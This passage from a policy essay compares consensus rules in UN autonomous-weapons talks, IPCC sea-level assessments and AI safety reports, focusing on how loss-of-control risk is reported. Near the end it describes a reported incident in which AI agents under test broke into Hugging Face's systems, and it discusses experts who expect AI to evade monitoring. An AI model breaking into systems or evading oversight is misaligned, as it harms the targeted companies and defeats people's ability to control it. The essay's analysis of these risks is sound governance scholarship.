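Every party had the same veto. Austria and Cuba disliked the result but let the report through, presumably because they preferred a weak text to none, as Underdal's law predicts. Turkey is further evidence for the law, since it is much less powerful than the United States or Russia but also made its consent depend on qualifying language, and got it. Power probably mattered too, because a delegation with ten lawyers can redraft text faster than a small one can object. The case cannot fully separate the two explanations, since the two states that reportedly did most of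 the cutting are also major developers of the weapons.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The September report went to a review conference of all the parties, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states, including 70 parties to the CCW, had by then said they supported negotiating binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven of these states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed such negotiations. The campaign group Article 36 had predicted the outcome a year earlier. Its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* described it as close to likely that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

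Russia began by blocking the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold, who writes for an organization that favors a treaty, recorded how the proposal then changed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
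3. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2:00 on Saturday the text said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
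6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If so, the majority gave up the binding protocol without meeting Russia's main objection, although the concession may have helped satisfy the United States.

The verb in the Geneva mandate matters less than the absence of the word "convention". In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments completed that treaty five years later. The Geneva mandate refers only to "an instrument", which could turn out to be a set of voluntary guidelines. Any state can also veto the Geneva instrument, because the parties must elaborate it by consensus.

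The outcome is still slightly better than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the group Løvold writes for, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

### The same subject under majority voting

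Nearly all the CCW's parties also belong to the General Assembly, which has 193 members and can adopt resolutions by majority. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons several times.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A UN report on governments' views |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
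| Disarmament committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | CCW parties should complete their elements with a view to negotiations |

Russia voted against all three. In Geneva its refusal removed a word that most states wanted, but in New York in December 2024 it was one of only three states voting against, with 166 in favour. Human Rights Watch (2024) called that figure a record and took it as a sign that treaty talks were urgent. Both forums dealt with the same subject and included most of the same states, so the comparison is good evidence that the consensus rule itself changes what a text can contain.

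The vote counts exaggerate the difference, though. A government risks little by supporting a request for a report or a meeting. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution while opposing new binding rules, then voted against the 2025 resolution. By September 2026, only 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate, far fewer than had voted for the resolutions. None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations, although a majority could have done so without Russia's permission. Many governments evidently preferred to keep the subject in Geneva, where the major military powers take part. South Africa and Brazil both wanted negotiations, but South Africa warned against moving them elsewhere and Brazil called the CCW the best path.

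The 70 parties that favored negotiations are about 55 percent of the CCW's 128 members, enough for a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would have required 86 votes if every member had voted. If abstentions did not count, as in the General Assembly, 70 votes would have met the two-thirds rule as long as no more than 35 states voted no. Majority voting would therefore probably have saved the negotiating mandate, but not under every version of the rule.

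States also had ways around the deadlock. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told them in August that they had a procedural option if consensus failed. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. Supporters could also leave the CCW, as governments did with landmines. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* contrasts the convention's protocol, which only restricts mines, with the separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

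None of these routes can bind a state that refuses to join, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out of the landmine ban. Singapore said in September that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities were not parties.

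A treaty without the leading military powers might still influence them. It would stop its members from buying or fielding the banned weapons, which would shrink the market, and it could make using them more embarrassing for anyone. India's concern about stigma suggests that at least one reluctant government expects a rule to have some effect on states that don't sign it.

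## How scientific assessments treat severe but uncertain outcomes

The diplomats in Geneva either had weapons programs to protect or wanted to restrict someone else's. Scientists who write official assessments of a danger usually have no such stake, and their reports impose no duties. If they also leave out the worst outcomes when seeking agreement, vetoes and commercial interests can't fully explain such omissions.

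### Sea-level figures without fast-moving ice

The best-documented case is the 2007 sea-level projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. An ice sheet can raise the sea by melting at its surface or by sliding faster into the ocean. Scientists could model the melting fairly well by then, but satellites had recently shown glaciers speeding up in ways that no model reproduced. The IPCC's report projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by the end of the century, and stated that this range therefore excluded rapid changes in ice flow.

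According to Grist, about 600 scientists worked on the physical science report, which drew 30,000 comments and was condensed into a 21-page summary. The central projection of 0.34 meters of sea level rise was within 10 percent of the figure in the previous report, from 2001, but the upper limit had fallen from 0.89 to 0.59 meters. A reader looking only at the numbers might have concluded that the worst case was now a third lower.

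The summary did warn that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that understanding was too limited to put a number on them. In its one illustration, ice flow sped up in step with temperature and added 0.1 to 0.2 meters to the upper limits. The 2001 summary had estimated how much the West Antarctic ice sheet might contribute in later centuries, but the 2007 summary didn't mention that ice sheet, as a passage in Grist points out. *Clarity on uncertainty*, a commentary from the time, puts the possible rise from its melting at another 5 meters and notes that the IPCC left such "wild cards" to caveats in the full report.

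In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that seeking consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers anchor on that outcome once a report attaches a number to it. They thought the IPCC had already established that climate science was credible, so governments now needed to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus "may exclude or downplay". IEEE Spectrum interviewed Michael Oppenheimer, who had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, and wrote that the panel sometimes omits "contentious and hotly debated items" to get its main points across.

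Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical science report, and several colleagues rejected this criticism in a letter to the journal Science, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called some of it misleading and denied that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. They had a good case on the numbers. The 2007 report explained that the 2001 range would have looked similar if its scientists had treated uncertainty in the same way, so the reduced upper limit isn't evidence that anyone trimmed it. The critics had a stronger case about the missing estimate, because the IPCC could have asked ice specialists for their own judgments and published the range, even without a model that everyone trusted.

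Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed participants to find out why the earlier agreement on West Antarctica had collapsed. They concluded that new observations had made the scientists less certain, but that the way the IPCC chose the writing groups and the way members worked together also mattered (abstract reproduced in Curry 2012, *On the rapid disintegration of projections*).

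The IPCC brought the ice sheets back into its sea-level projections in stages. In 2013 it included faster ice flow and raised the top of its likely range for the end of the century to 0.82 meters. It still declined to rely on another family of models, which projected a larger rise, because scientists had no consensus about their reliability. In 2021 it reported that, with very high emissions, it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 and 5 meters by 2150. It labeled these figures "low confidence" and kept them apart from its main range, which went up to about 1 meter for 2100.

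The omitted material returned once the evidence improved, as defenders of consensus expect, but ice flow took six years to return and the extreme case took fourteen. In the meantime, coastal planners who used the 2007 table relied on figures that left out the largest uncertainty.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that predictions about the ice sheets were part of a pattern they called "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists value restraint, skepticism, dispassion and moderation, and these norms push them toward the less alarming estimate even if nobody objects to the more alarming one. Besides West Antarctica, the study covered predictions of Arctic ozone loss. Brysse and colleagues found that scientists had under-predicted at least some key features of global warming, particularly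 in the IPCC's physical science reports, and had over-predicted less often.

Career incentives may also lead scientists to play down severe risks. The climate scientist James Hansen described a "John Mercer effect", named after a researcher who warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen (2007) noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, although it was not obvious who was right. He also believed that scientists who played down the dangers were more successful at getting research funding.

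This thesis calls for caution because it rests on selected cases and its supporters overlap. Oppenheimer co-wrote all three studies that argue for it, and Oreskes co-wrote two. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, disputed a newspaper article that made a broader version of the claim, telling Science Feedback that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Both sides could be right, because average temperature is much easier to project than the behavior of an ice sheet. Scientists also have a reason for restraint, since people may ignore the next warning if the last one proved false.

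The tendency to avoid dramatic claims may have affected AI too, for instance when scholars objected to including long-term risks in the EU's 2019 guidelines. It is probably weaker now. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An AI scientist who mentions that risk can now point to prominent people who share the concern, which Mercer could not do in 1978.

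### What governments cut from a summary

Scientists write the chapters of an IPCC report, but member governments must agree on every line of the summary for policymakers. The scientists attend the approval session and can resist wording that contradicts their chapters, but they can't make governments keep a sentence. Government editing doesn't explain why the 2007 summary's projections left out ice flow, because the projections in the scientists' own chapters excluded it too.

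The clearest example of governments cutting material is the 2014 summary on mitigation (reducing emissions). The scientists' draft included charts of emissions by country income group, which governments removed at a meeting in Berlin. Negotiators were due to finish a new climate treaty in Paris the following year, and the charts could have influenced the argument over who should cut emissions most.

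Governments also shortened the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the underlying chapter, complained that they had removed almost 75 percent of the text by cutting whatever made any single government uncomfortable. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

In 2007 the scientists left out a severe possibility because they couldn't agree how to estimate it. In 2014 governments deleted facts that were well measured and didn't concern extreme outcomes, because of what those facts implied about responsibility. An assessment that needs agreement from scientists and then from governments can therefore lose both its worst cases and its most awkward facts.

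### A report that governments do not approve

The governments at the Bletchley summit started a similar assessment for AI, the International AI Safety Report, but didn't give themselves a line-by-line veto. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who also helped write the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says he and the writing team had "full discretion" over its content. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also commented, and the writers used comments where they thought it appropriate. The report was published even though the printed list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

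Every edition of the report has acknowledged disagreement over loss of control. In 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". The January 2025 edition said that loss of control could lead to the marginalization or extinction of humanity. It also said that losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Researchers, it added, had described the path to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

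The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report explains why experts disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control. Systems would have to be able to undermine that control and tend to use the ability, and people would have to deploy them where they can do harm. Experts who find the scenario implausible doubt that systems will ever have the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time. The report concludes that the risk has an uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. It does not estimate the likelihood or say how many experts hold each view.

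This is much better than the IPCC's treatment of ice flow in 2007, because the extreme outcome appears in the main text along with the arguments against it. One reason is that no member of the group had to accept a shared estimate. The advisers ranged from Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who have warned of catastrophe, to Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology.

The report makes no policy recommendations. It raises the question of whether there should be rules on what AI systems may access and do in different environments, but leaves the answer to policymakers. It also says that researchers still find it difficult to assess when the likelihood that a model would undermine control is high enough to justify mandatory safeguards. This difficulty gives some scientific support to governments that have not set a threshold, but it doesn't explain why they also stopped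 promising to work on one.

In 2026 the writers also narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The EU code's chairs had narrowed its scope in a similar way. In the report's case, though, the UN's new scientific panel covers most of the dropped subjects, and the writers said they wanted to complement its work.

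### The UN panel's broad consensus

The UN panel's mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, but they serve as individuals, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel seeks agreement more than the International AI Safety Report does. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the panel's first report, published in July, as "a broad consensus among its members", though no member had to endorse every point.

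Scientific panels can agree on alarming conclusions, including about loss of control. In its preliminary report, the UN scientific panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

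The report is weaker on disagreement, which the panel has a mandate to document. On the economy, it contrasts a forecast that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. It gives no comparable range of views on loss of control, and it does not include that risk among its examples of subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It also does not mention that some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, as Bengio and colleagues had stated five months earlier. A search for agreement can evidently leave out skeptical views as well as alarming ones.

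The panel is also supposed to avoid prescribing policy, but it interpreted this restriction loosely. It called a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems the "most urgent governance shift required". It was more restrained about risk thresholds. It observed that developers define their own and that nobody outside verifies them, but it did not propose a common threshold.

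Some critics thought the effort to be neutral had distorted the report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train it. If so, the omission resembles the cut governments made in Berlin, which also left out who is responsible.

The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September and examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. These are nearly the same as the three conditions in the February report, which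 used evidence from before December 2025 and judged that systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Annual reports on AI can go out of date within months, so short briefs are probably a sensible addition.

The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The IPCC's summary would have benefited from a similar statement beside its sea-level table, saying that uncertainty about a severe outcome isn't evidence against it.

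Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief presents corporate failure as a technical mystery and sidelines legal liability. They also found the panel's workings opaque. Their first objection is partly fair because the panel described agents that adopt their own goals as the graver concern, though it did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson.

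Neither the brief nor the International AI Safety Report proves that scientists will keep extreme risks in a text whenever governments lack a veto. Bengio had a leading role in both, and in the EU's code. A chair who took these risks less seriously might have produced a different text under the same rules.

### Printing the disagreement

These cases suggest that drafters should publish the range of views, including minority positions and unlikely outcomes, instead of only what everyone accepts. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that people will lose control of an AI system, with catastrophic results. Four say 0.1 percent, three say 2 percent and three say 20 percent. The table shows four ways to report these estimates.

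| Drafting rule | What the report prints |
|---|---|
| Only what all ten accept | "Advanced AI may pose risks that need further study." |
| Mention the dispute | "Experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control." |
| One middle figure | "The median expert estimate is 2 percent." |
| The range, with reasons | "Four experts say 0.1 percent because they expect monitoring to work. Three say 2 percent because they expect it to fail occasionally. Three say 20 percent because they expect AI systems to learn to evade it." |

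In the earlier example of three governments, a measure against a grave risk was worth its cost if the probability was at least 1 in 100. The first two versions don't help a government decide whether the probability is that high. The middle figure does, but it leaves out the three experts who think the danger is ten times greater, much as the 2007 table left out fast-moving ice. With the full range, the government learns that six of the ten estimates justify the measure and that the experts disagree about monitoring, which researchers can test.

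The drawback is that policymakers can choose the estimate they like. A minister who opposes the measure can quote the four experts at 0.1 percent and ignore the rest. Companies can exploit published doubt too, and an AI developer that wanted to delay a rule could quote the same skeptical experts. Asterisk notes that environmentalists once treated uncertainty about the climate as a reason to act. But Oreskes, who co-wrote the least-drama study, had already argued in *Merchants of Doubt*, written with Erik Conway, that campaigns financed by fossil fuel companies were the central obstacle to stabilizing the climate.

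But policymakers can also choose what they like from a vague text. A minister can use "experts disagree" to support any decision without defending an assumption, whereas one who relies on the 0.1 percent estimate has to explain why monitoring will work. The range is harder to abuse if the report also gives the number of experts who hold each view, since "some experts" could mean one dissenter or half the field.

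Numerical estimates depend on which experts the drafters ask, and nobody can check them against a record if the event has never happened. The 2024 interim report warned that expert opinion could offer guidance but "cannot replace research". In 2021 the IPCC printed the extreme figure separately and labeled it low confidence, which seems a reasonable compromise.

The method suits assessments better than rules, because a report can include three estimates of the same risk, but a treaty must either require a shutdown mechanism or not. Negotiators could still attach a record of the clauses they rejected, with each side's reasons. In Geneva, such a record would have replaced much of the anonymous testimony about who cut what. States that prefer to object in private would probably resist it, and under formal consensus they could veto the record too.

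The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could try this without new authority, because its mandate already includes documenting disagreement. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.
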